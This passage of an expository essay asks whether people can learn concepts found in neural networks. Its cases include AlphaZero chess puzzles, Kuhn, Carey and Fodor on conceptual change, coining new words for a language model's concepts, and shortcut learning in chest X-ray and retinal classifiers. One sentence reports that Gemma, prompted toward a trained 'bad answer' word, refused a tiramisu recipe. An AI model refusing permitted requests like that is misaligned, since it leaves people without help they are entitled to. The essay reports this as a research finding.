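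The four grandmasters had all held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts that the others did not get. They first solved puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each phase had four puzzles per concept. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

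| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues call this gain statistically significant and report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Even if the gains and losses varied as little as the published counts allow, the standard error would be about 0.3. The average gain would still be more than two standard errors above zero, though the true standard error could be larger. A cruder check uses only the ten concepts where the score changed. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as lopsided as 8 to 2 would happen by chance about 11% of the time.

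The lack of a control group matters more. The early version of AlphaZero had trained on random positions for comparison, but all four grandmasters studied concept puzzles, so they may simply have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely with players who look for unobvious ideas for a living. Differences in puzzle difficulty could also have affected scores. The researchers call the result a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger study.

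It is also unclear whether the grandmasters learned new concepts or new combinations of familiar ones. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen, and comes out better if the pawn is on h6 but loses if it is not.

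The concept combines two standard ideas, provoking a weakness and sacrificing a piece. According to Schut and colleagues, only their use together in these positions is novel. They also fitted a graph of links between concepts, which connected this one to the familiar ideas of gaining space and recapturing pieces. This suggests that the concept is a recombination of known ideas. But they admit that they can't say exactly what its puzzles have in common, and the grandmaster who studied them seems to have learned something anyway. He went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4, and described one of the plans as useful but "not natural". If nobody ever finds a short description of what the puzzles share, this would be a new concept.

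### Kuhn, Carey and Fodor on conceptual change

Philosophers and psychologists debated whether people can acquire truly new concepts long before neural networks made the question practical. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian Thomas Kuhn argued that successive scientific theories can be "incommensurable", meaning that no shared vocabulary can express both without loss. For instance, "mass" is constant in Newton's theory but can turn into energy in Einstein's.

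Critics replied that if this were true, historians couldn't explain old theories to modern readers. Kuhn answered in a 1983 essay, "Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability", by distinguishing translation from language learning. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston. Kuhn argued that no modern phrase captures everything they used the word for, because they learned it together with a cluster of related terms. But a historian can learn the whole cluster and then use the word as they did.

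If Kuhn is right, people can learn a concept that they cannot translate. His account is also a reason to expect problems from studying machine concepts one at a time. Schut and colleagues looked for a single concept behind each of AlphaZero's plans, but they acknowledge that a plan may depend on several.

The psychologist Susan Carey, in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), describes how children acquire such concepts. Young children learn to recite "one, two, three, four" before they know which numbers the words stand for. They work out what "one" means, then "two", then "three", and eventually grasp that each word in the list stands for one more than the word before. In this process, which Carey calls bootstrapping, the memorised words serve as placeholders that the child gradually gives meaning. She argues that it lets children think things they couldn't express with their earlier concepts.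 This takes most children a year or more, so a person's failure to learn a machine concept in a few sessions is weak evidence that people can't learn it.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought this kind of learning was impossible. In *The Language of Thought* (1975) he argued that learning a concept means forming and testing a hypothesis about what it applies to. To form the hypothesis that "green" applies to green things, a learner must already be able to think of green. People can therefore build complex concepts from simpler ones, but they can't learn the simplest ones, which must be innate. On this view, Carey's bootstrapping assumes the concepts it is supposed to produce.

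Fodor's argument matters most for alien concepts. If he is right, people can't acquire any concept that they can't build out of their innate ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope that any knowledge a machine has can become human knowledge, but that would then require a rich enough stock of innate concepts. Whether or not Fodor is right, some concepts can still count as new, because a concept that people build from a great many familiar parts would qualify. A learning experiment can't easily settle the dispute between Fodor and Carey, since a grandmaster who improves might be learning as Carey describes or assembling old parts as Fodor would say.

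### Features that predict but may not be worth learning

Some predictive features may not be worth adopting as human concepts. An adversarial example is an image altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. In a well-known case, a network classified a slightly altered picture of a panda as a gibbon. Other adversarial examples look like nonsense to people.

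Engineers at first treated these cases as mistakes. Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, reviews evidence that the networks may be detecting features that help predict what is in an image but that people can't make sense of. He argues that scientists need a way to tell whether such features are worth investigating or are artefacts of how networks process images.

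An artifact of processing can keep predicting when the data come from somewhere else, unlike an artifact of data collection. For example, the bright spots of lens flare in a photograph aren't objects in the scene, but their position depends on where the light source was, so they carry real information to anyone who understands lenses. Similarly, a network's features might predict well in every dataset, improve on every known concept and have no short definition, yet give people more information about the network than about the world. Passing several of the five tests would not rule this out.

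### The proposal to invent new words

Hewitt and colleagues want researchers to invent words for machine concepts, as people did with "doomscroll". They argue that a good word is specific enough to be informative, general enough to be reused, and easy to combine with existing words. A new word also helps keep people from seeing human ideas where there are none. In 2017 OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new word instead, as a reminder that what it tracks probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

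The method adds a made-up word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and training adjusts only the new word's list until prompts containing the word produce the desired kind of answer. To capture the model's own idea of a good answer, the researchers had Gemma, a small Google model, score its own answers, then trained a word on the contrast between the best and the worst. When asked for answers that were extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote effusively and rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average. When asked for the opposite, it rated them 3.2 and in one example refused to give a recipe for tiramisu. The gap is small, but the example suggests that Gemma may count refusals as bad answers.

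Hewitt and colleagues also answer the objection that human and machine concepts will converge as models grow, since larger models already share more of people's abilities. They reply that models may well look more human as they approach human level, but models beyond it will do things that people don't know how to do. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because superhuman performance can come from computing power alone. Another objection is that a complete map of a network's parts would make new words unnecessary. They respond that biologists have mapped all the connections in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still don't understand how it works.

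A follow-up gives some support to the view that existing words are enough. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma on new words for seven simple ideas, such as flattery, wrong answers and short answers. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the examples it had trained on. The researchers then asked Gemma to describe each word in English and used the descriptions in the prompt instead, which closed 83% of the gap. The main exception was a word that made Gemma overuse "like", where the new word closed the whole gap and the description only 32%. But people had picked all seven ideas and already had names for them, so the experiment is weak evidence about ideas that only a machine has.

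In the same experiments, the researchers trained a word to produce single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for synonyms. One of its suggestions was "lack". When they asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. People can use "lack" to shorten answers without knowing why it works, so being able to control a model is not enough to show that they have learned its concept. To show that, they would have to recognise the concept in new cases themselves, as the grandmasters had to do with AlphaZero's puzzles.

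## Chest X-ray classifiers that learned the hospital instead of the disease

Some of the best-documented artifacts come from neural networks trained to find disease in chest X-rays. Several scored almost perfectly in testing, but researchers later found that much of their score was due to recognising where an image came from. An artifact becomes a *shortcut* when a model relies on it instead of the property its makers wanted it to learn.

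### How a model learns a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) demonstrates the problem with a toy example, a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions.

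Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all separate the training pictures, so the network could not infer from them which rule people had in mind. Animals also use cues that people didn't intend. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, which rats see poorly, but were actually smelling the paint.

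In medical imaging, this problem usually arises when a team pools images from two hospitals. One hospital has sicker patients, so more of its images are labeled "pneumonia". The two sets of images also look different because the hospitals use different machines and software. A network can therefore avoid many errors just by telling the hospitals apart.

Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 100 X-rays, and a classifier recognises which hospital each X-ray came from and gives it that hospital's pneumonia rate as a score, ignoring the lungs.

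| Test images | Sick | Healthy | Score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B together | 100 | 100 | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.80 |
| Hospital A only | 80 | 20 | 0.8 for everyone | 0.50 |
| Hospital B only | 20 | 80 | 0.2 for everyone | 0.50 |
| Hospital C, not used in training | 50 | 50 | the same for everyone | 0.50 |

Pairing each of the 100 sick patients from A and B with each of the 100 healthy ones gives 10,000 pairs. In 6,400 of them, the sick patient is from A and the healthy one is from B, so the classifier ranks them correctly. In another 3,200, both patients are from the same hospital and their scores tie, and each tie counts as half a correct ranking. The AUC is therefore (6,400 + 1,600) / 10,000 = 0.80. Testing on new X-rays from A and B together doesn't expose the problem, but testing each hospital separately or testing at C does.

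### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found much the same pattern in real data. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Part of this gap was real, because most of Mount Sinai's images were bedside scans of patients too unstable to go to the radiology department. Part of it probably came from the labels, because the program that read Mount Sinai's radiology reports counted an image as positive even if the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

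A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two places and 0.815 on patients from Indiana. When the Mount Sinai and NIH patients were scored separately, its AUC was much lower, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. Zech and colleagues ranked the combined patients by hospital alone and got an AUC of 0.861.

By the recovered-share formula, the hospital's identity recovers 84% of the network's above-chance performance (0.361 out of 0.431). That would be an excellent translation if the hospital's identity were related to pneumonia. To test whether networks exploit the hospital's identity, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals.

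| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. The more the rates differed, the better it did at those hospitals and the worse it did in Indiana. There were only 39 pneumonia images from Indiana, so each figure in the last column could be off by almost 0.1, but the gap between the columns is too large and regular to be luck.

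A separate network, trained only to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Heat maps highlighted the corners of the images, where technicians place a metal token to mark the patient's left or right side. Painting over the tokens would not have solved the problem, because when Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

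Training on one hospital's images isn't a complete fix either. A network could tell Mount Sinai's ward patients from its emergency patients every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they reviewed the images by hand.

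### COVID-19 and the shoulders at the top of the picture

Early in the pandemic, many teams published networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with very high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that these teams had often taken all their positive images from one source and all their negatives from another. This is the worst case, because any difference between the sources then predicts the disease perfectly. Some training techniques can weaken a misleading association, but Janizek explains in the University of Washington's *Allen School researchers discover medical AI models rely on shortcuts* (2021) that they don't work when the association is perfect.

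DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a dataset. The negatives were 112,120 NIH X-rays, and the positives came from a repository of 408 images that volunteers had gathered from websites and the figures of scientific papers. The team also built a second dataset that they expected to be cleaner, with positives and negatives from the same region of Spain. Networks trained on either dataset had AUCs above 0.99 on held-back images from that dataset. On the other dataset, one network fell to 0.76 and the other to 0.70, losing roughly half or more of their above-chance performance.

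The drop remained when the researchers tried to account for how visible the disease was in the images. Images in scientific papers probably show obvious disease, while the Spanish positives were people with a positive laboratory test, whose lungs may have looked normal. The researchers therefore relabelled the Spanish images so that only those in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 counted as positive. The drop also remained when they used simpler networks.

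The team first used saliency maps to find out what the networks were relying on. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often they highlighted the left/right markers, arrows drawn on the image, or the image's edges. The team then trained a generative adversarial network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative, similar to the morphing that Ludwig and Mullainathan used on mug shots. It changed how cloudy the lungs looked, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also added and removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The altered images usually changed the original classifiers' predictions, so the classifiers had been relying on at least some of the altered features.

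Last, the researchers edited images by hand. When they put the marker from a positive X-ray onto a negative one, the network's estimated chance of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one in two. Only about 4 in 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. In another negative X-ray, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive images, and the estimate rose from about 1 in 76,000 to just under 1%. Each test used only one or two images, but unlike a heat map, the tests show that changing a feature caused the estimate to change.

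According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team audited hundreds of networks. Network design had little effect on the results, while changing the data had a large effect.

### Why an external test can miss a shortcut

The scores of 0.70 and 0.76 on outside data probably overstate how well the networks detected COVID-19. If men made up more of the positive cases than of the negative ones in both datasets, a network that could tell men from women would beat chance in both without detecting any disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to predict the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and they reached AUCs of about 0.95 or more on both datasets. The position of the patients also differed between positives and negatives in a similar way in both. The team concluded that real signs of disease accounted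 for only a minority of the classifiers' performance.

Zech and colleagues give an example of a flaw that no number of external tests would reveal. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and the tube is easy to see on an X-ray. A network trained on such images might learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It would do well at every hospital that treats collapsed lungs this way, but miss patients who have just arrived in the emergency room and don't have a tube yet. This isn't strictly a shortcut as Geirhos and colleagues define it, because it doesn't fail when the hospital changes, but it is just as bad for a doctor and harder to catch.

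An external test can therefore expose a shortcut but can't rule one out, so researchers also need some knowledge of which features should matter.

### Sharpness and contrast

In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* (2021), Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues cut out the parts of the images outside the lungs, where many of the markers lay, and found that the source of the images still introduced a strong bias.

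Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, studied sharpness and contrast, two image properties that cropping can't remove. Both vary with a hospital's machines and software. Lung disease also appears on an X-ray as a change in contrast, so nobody can simply delete these properties.

They trained networks that could each detect only sharpness or only contrast. For sharpness, they took 46,894 X-rays of patients with no findings, split them at random into two halves, and changed the sharpness of one half. A network trained to tell the halves apart could only use sharpness, because the halves were otherwise alike. They did the same for contrast and called the resulting networks "shortcut detectives". Before using each network, they tested it on a COVID-19 dataset thought to be free of the shortcut, where its AUC had to be about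 0.5, and on the same dataset with the shortcut deliberately added, where it had to be close to 1. The networks passed, with AUCs of 0.47 to 0.56 on the first test and perfect separation on the second.

The team then ran the detectives on COVIDx, a popular public dataset compiled by computer scientists. The sharpness detective had never been trained on images of sick patients, but it separated COVID-19 patients from the others with an AUC of 0.84. The contrast detective's AUC was 0.81. On three datasets curated by medical professionals, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

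Zhang and colleagues also trained one ordinary COVID-19 classifier on COVIDx and another on images from Henry Ford Health, where the positive and negative images came from the same hospitals over the same months. The COVIDx classifier scored 1.00 on its own test images but 0.57 to 0.61 on the three curated datasets. The Henry Ford classifier scored 0.78 on its own images and 0.75 to 0.79 on the others. The usual internal test would therefore have favored the COVIDx classifier, even though it did much worse on outside images.

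The detectives' results also reveal a problem with the morphing method. When the team mixed real X-rays with synthetic ones from a generative model, the contrast detective had an AUC of 0.05. It ranked almost every pair in the wrong order, so reversing its scores would separate real from synthetic images with an AUC of 0.95. The synthetic images look convincing to people, but a researcher who uses them to explain a classifier may describe the generator's quirks instead.

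Tools for finding shortcuts detect only the ones their makers thought to look for, and this is true of newer tools too. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) responds to a systematic review that found no clinically viable COVID-19 imaging models a year into the pandemic. It presents free software, developed and tested on X-rays from 39 centres in seven countries. The software screens images for likely shortcuts listed by radiologists and data scientists, so it can't remove a shortcut that isn't on the list. It removed all the text and annotations from 88.5% of test images, and another 8.9% had none to remove. The team also showed why removing text is useful. Networks trained on images with text to recognise the direction of the X-ray beam did worse when the text was removed from the test images, but networks trained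 without text did not.

### Predicting race from an X-ray

In the COVID-19 studies, researchers eventually identified cues that the networks were using. They have had much less success with networks that predict a patient's race. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) used three large collections of chest X-rays labelled with patients' self-reported race, including Asian, Black and White. Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Networks trained on one collection and tested on another had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99, far above any of the external results for pneumonia or COVID-19.

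The team first tried to explain the predictions with familiar variables. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together gave 0.65 on a collection where the image networks scored 0.97 to 0.99, so these variables recovered a little under a third of the networks' improvement over chance (0.5). A network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases scored only 0.75. Disease may therefore matter more than the diagnosis labels suggest, although changing the training set could lower the score for other reasons.

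Gichoya and colleagues then damaged the images to see when the signal would disappear. It survived when they clipped the brightest pixels to hide the bones. For most ninths of the image, the networks did nearly as well with that piece alone as with the whole. They did better than chance even at a resolution of 4 by 4 pixels. The researchers also filtered out the broad shapes and kept only the fine texture, until the radiologists among them could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray, and the networks still performed well. They concluded that they could not isolate any feature responsible.

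A signal that is everywhere in the image and survives the loss of all visible anatomy looks a lot like the hospital signal that Zech and colleagues found, which is a reason to suspect an artifact of how staff take and process the images. Gichoya and colleagues argued against this. A quirk of one hospital shouldn't work at another, and the networks also succeeded when trained on images from a single machine or a single hospital. In two of the collections, all patients went through the same process at the same places, "presumably independently of race".

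The word "presumably" matters there, because if hospitals tend to image patients of different races under different conditions, perhaps because some groups more often arrive seriously ill, the difference could appear everywhere and pass every external test. There is now some evidence for such a link. Lotter, in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), traced part of the signal to settings used in taking and processing the images. Correcting for these settings also reduced underdiagnosis bias, the tendency of disease-detecting networks to wrongly label patients from some groups as healthy. There is similar evidence from heart ultrasound. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), found that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos at other institutions too. Their race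 predictions were less accurate, did not carry over well, and seemed to come from known differences between the patient groups.

Settings that influence a prediction don't necessarily account for all of it, and nobody has yet identified the rest of the X-ray signal. It could come from other settings that no one has examined. Gichoya and colleagues also leave open that it could come from many differences in body composition, each too small to notice. They define race as a social category and note that people differ more genetically within races than between them, so there may be no single bodily feature to find. For now, the unexplained part of the signal belongs with the features that nobody has translated.

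A network built to detect disease could be using race as a shortcut without its makers or the radiologist noticing, because neither can see race in the image. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* reports that 882 AI-enabled medical devices had been approved in the United States by May 2024, 671 of them for radiology.

### Beer and refried beans

In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) aimed to show that a good score can mean little. They trained ordinary networks to predict from knee X-rays whether a person avoids beer or refried beans, and got AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. No one thinks diet affects the knee in a way that would explain these results. The researchers linked them to several confounding variables that the networks could detect in the images,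 and found that preprocessing the images was not enough to remove these variables.

The beer network's AUC is well above the 0.625 of Ludwig and Mullainathan's mug-shot network, which did lead to features that predicted judges' decisions in new cases. So a researcher can't judge from the AUC alone whether a network has discovered something. Hill and colleagues want a higher standard of evidence before anyone announces that a network has found a new medical property in an image.

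Apart from race, researchers worked out much of what the X-ray networks were responding to, and existing words were enough to describe it: a metal token, the height of the shoulders, the sharpness of the picture. They mostly learned that there had been no medical concept to translate, so these cases should not be counted as failures of translation. If they had assumed that a network with an AUC of 0.99 must have detected some feature of COVID-19, they could have spent years looking for a new sign of the disease in the lungs.

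## Retinal photographs and tumour slides: features that doctors learned to see

Researchers who examined the X-ray networks mostly found traces of the hospital. In photographs of the retina and microscope slides of bowel tumours, people found features of the body itself, learned to recognise them and checked them on new patients.

### Measuring the eye by hand

Poplin and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.97 for predicting sex from the retina, the highest of several AUCs for this task. Korot and colleagues got 0.93. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reported 0.80, using 135,667 photographs from an eye clinic in Bern without excluding any for blur or disease.

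They also sorted 260 of their network's predictions by what the photograph showed. When the optic disc and the macula (the central part of the retina, around the fovea) were visible, the network was right 145 times and wrong 61 times. When they were not, it was right 25 times and wrong 29 times. The sample is small, but the result differs from the X-ray case, where almost any part of the picture was enough to identify the hospital.

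Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, set the networks aside and asked how well ordinary anatomical measurements predict sex. They photographed the right eyes of 112 healthy young adults in Japan, 76 men and 36 women. They measured how oval the optic disc was, the angles at which the main arteries and veins leave it, and the curve that the arteries follow. They also measured colour in eight small circles around the disc, and calculated the redness of each circle as

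redness = R / (R + G + B),

where R, G and B are its average red, green and blue values. In the circle on the side facing the fovea, redness averaged 0.52 in men and 0.49 in women, a gap about as large as the typical spread within each sex.

These differences have plausible causes. The choroid, a layer of blood vessels behind the retina, is thinner in men, so its large vessels show through and make the retina look redder. Women's eyes are shaped more like a rugby ball, which brings the arteries closer to the macula.

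A weighted sum of seven of the measurements scored 77.9%. Yamashita and colleagues call this a "discrimination accuracy rate" in their abstract, but their results section shows that it is an AUC of 0.78, and Korot and colleagues also list it as an AUC. The distinction matters because 68% of the volunteers were men, so guessing "man" every time would have been 68% accurate, and an accuracy of 78% would have been a modest gain.

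Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues repeated the exercise in *Sex determination using color fundus parameters in older adults* (2023), with 42 measurements on 1,653 eyes from the Japanese island of Kumejima, and got an AUC of 0.80. The same group's *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023) followed 109 schoolchildren. The AUC was 0.56 at age eight and a half and 0.46 a year later, which is about chance. It then rose to 0.66, and to 0.73 at eleven and a half. A difference that appears around puberty is hard to explain as a camera artefact.

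### How much of the network's performance the measurements recover

With the hand measurements at 0.78 and Poplin's network at 0.97, the recovered share is (0.78 − 0.50) / (0.97 − 0.50), or about 60%. It changes a lot with the choice of study:

| Network | AUC | Share recovered by the 112-eye formula (0.78) | Share recovered by the 1,653-eye formula (0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues | 0.97 | 59% | 65% |
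| Korot and colleagues | 0.93 | 65% | 71% |
| Munk and colleagues | 0.80 | 93% | 101% |

The last row means very little, because Munk's photographs included badly diseased eyes, which made the network's task harder, while Yamashita's volunteers had healthy ones. The other two rows also compare different people. Yamashita's first group was young, Japanese and mostly short-sighted, and Poplin's patients were largely middle-aged people in Britain and the United States. The 0.78 comes from only 112 eyes, so it could be off by almost 0.1 in either direction. Running a strong network and the hand measurements on the same photographs would settle the matter, but nobody seems to have done so.

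Yamashita's team also took their measurements from earlier eye research, so even a reliable 60% would not show that the network uses them.

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in a letter with the same title as Yamashita's first paper, started instead from a network that was 82.9% accurate on UK Biobank photographs. They collected their colleagues' guesses about what such networks detect, which ranged from the thickness of the optic nerve to traces of mascara.

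One guess was that the network relied on a pattern caused by X chromosome inactivation. In women, one of the two X chromosomes is inactive in each cell, and which one varies from cell to cell. This might leave a pattern in the light-sensitive cells of the retina. People with Turner syndrome have a single X chromosome and cannot have the pattern, so a network that relied on it should misclassify them. But the network classified 33 of 36 of them as female, and the team dropped the idea.

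They then covered parts of each photograph with grey squares and watched how the score changed. The area around the optic disc mattered in about 80% of 120 photographs and the centre of the macula in about half. The team drew boxes around the disc and the fovea in 15,000 photographs, but the boxes' sizes and positions did not separate men from women. They did not notice that the angles between the blood vessels differed until they had looked at hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly with high scores. Yamashita's team had arrived at the same feature from anatomy textbooks.

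Dieck's team did not find the colour difference, probably because they had evened out the colours before training. When they compared networks trained on raw photographs with networks trained on evened-out ones, the predictions overlapped surprisingly little, which suggests that colour carries information of its own.

### Fourteen hypotheses, of which five held up

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues used explanation images to form hunches, then tested them on photographs the network had never seen. They trained the network on only 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes, from a public collection and from Vancouver General Hospital. On new photographs, its AUC was 0.73 for the Vancouver set and 0.66 for the public collection.

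The researchers looked at heat maps and at photographs that a program had altered to change the network's prediction towards male or female. The "male" versions tended to gain thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc. From these images they formed 14 hypotheses, each about a measurable feature. Six concerned how much of the retina the vessels cover, overall and in different regions. Three concerned the number of vessel branches, the number of nodes where branches meet or end, and the total length of the branches. The other five were that men have a larger, brighter and sharper-edged optic disc, a darker ring around it, and a smaller vessel-free zone at the fovea.

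They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs and report that nine showed a significant difference in the expected direction, though their published figures put ten below the usual threshold of p = 0.05. They retested nine on another 400 photographs, leaving out vessel coverage of the macula, and five remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Each effect size in the table is the difference between the male and female averages divided by the spread within each sex.

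| Feature in male eyes | Effect size in 100 photographs | Effect size in 400 photographs | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| More vessel nodes | 0.98 | 0.30 | yes |
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | yes |
| Darker ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | yes |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | yes |
| More vessel coverage in the upper quarter nearest the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 | yes |
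| Larger optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | no |

The effects shrank by about two-thirds or more in most rows, as often happens when researchers keep the best results from a small sample. The five of fourteen hypotheses that passed are also weaker evidence than that count suggests. Nodes, branches and total length are nearly the same measurement, since a denser tree of vessels has more of all three. The p-values match one-sided tests, which are defensible because each hypothesis specified a direction. With two-sided tests, only nodes, branches and the dark ring would have passed.

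None of these features distinguishes the sexes well on its own. An effect size of 0.30 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.58, if the measurement follows a bell curve in both sexes.

### Teaching people to tell the sexes apart

Delavari's team then recruited 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. In each of 100 trials, participants saw a man's retinal photograph next to a woman's and had to pick the man's. They then trained for about 15 minutes, with a short presentation on the new features and 50 practice pairs with feedback. Afterwards they did another 100 trials without feedback.

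| Group | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 66.2% |

Participants ranked pairs, so their scores can be compared directly with the network's AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73. Delavari and colleagues suggest that people may have learned everything the researchers had drawn from the network. The scores are consistent with that, but the experiment had no group that practised with feedback without hearing the descriptions. Participants may have learned partly from the 50 practice pairs, as people can learn to recognise a face without being able to describe it. The trained ophthalmologists scored only about a third as far above chance as Poplin's model, which reached 0.97.

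Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. The researchers compare this with a study of people who sort day-old chicks by sex, a job that normally takes long experience. In that study, beginners did as well as the professionals once someone had pointed out the right feature. Finding the feature may be harder than learning it.

An online quiz by Dieck and colleagues gave a less encouraging result. It had a tutorial on vessel angles, 50 practice images with feedback and 50 test images. The 210 people who finished it averaged 54% correct, and the best reached about 70%. Judging one image is harder than comparing two, but that accounts for only a small part of the gap. Vessel angles may be harder to judge by eye than the vessels' general prominence, or Delavari's participants may have done better because they learned a longer list of features.

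### What remains in the retina, and the diabetic follow-up

Every retinal feature that people have confirmed so far can be described in ordinary terms, such as the angle of a vessel or the colour of the tissue around the disc. Nobody had used these features to tell men from women in a photograph, so they count as recombinations. They explain only part of the signal, and the rest is still untranslated.

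Researchers disagree about what the rest is likely to be. Yamashita and colleagues argue that no single feature separates the sexes well, and that networks do better because they add up many small differences. If they are right, the rest consists of more small differences, and careful measurement would reduce it. Dieck and colleagues think that networks use further features that remain "unknown or even unconceivable to us".

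When Yamashita and colleagues replaced their formula with a random forest, a method that can combine measurements in more complicated ways, the AUC rose only from 0.78 to 0.79. Closing the remaining gap therefore probably requires measurements that the team did not have, and these could be ordinary or strange. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, a later analysis of the Kumejima photographs, acknowledges that the known measurements are insufficient.

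In 2025, Delavari's group followed up with *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, which applied the same kind of network to people with diabetic retinopathy, a disease in which diabetes damages the small vessels of the retina. The researchers selected 2,967 photographs so that the men and women were similar in age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease. A network first trained on general images distinguished the sexes with an AUC of 0.72, and one first trained to distinguish them in healthy eyes had an AUC of 0.75. The heat maps highlighted the macula in women and the optic disc and outer vessels in men.

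The researchers suggest that women with the disease may run a higher risk of swelling in the macula, and men a higher risk of the form in which fragile new vessels grow. They did not test this hypothesis. The 2023 study was at the same stage when it had 14 untested hypotheses, most of which later failed.

A simpler explanation for the maps is that the pattern may have little to do with diabetes. Delavari and colleagues describe an earlier study, not about diabetic eyes, that used a different type of network and found that the optic disc gave most of the evidence for "male" and the macula most of the evidence for "female".

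### A survival model that pointed to fat

In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) studied slides of bowel tumours from the Medical University of Graz in Austria. The patients had stage II or III cancer, which has grown deep into the bowel wall or reached nearby lymph nodes but has not spread to distant organs. Chemotherapy after surgery helps only a small subset of stage II patients and has serious side effects, so doctors want to know who is at high risk.

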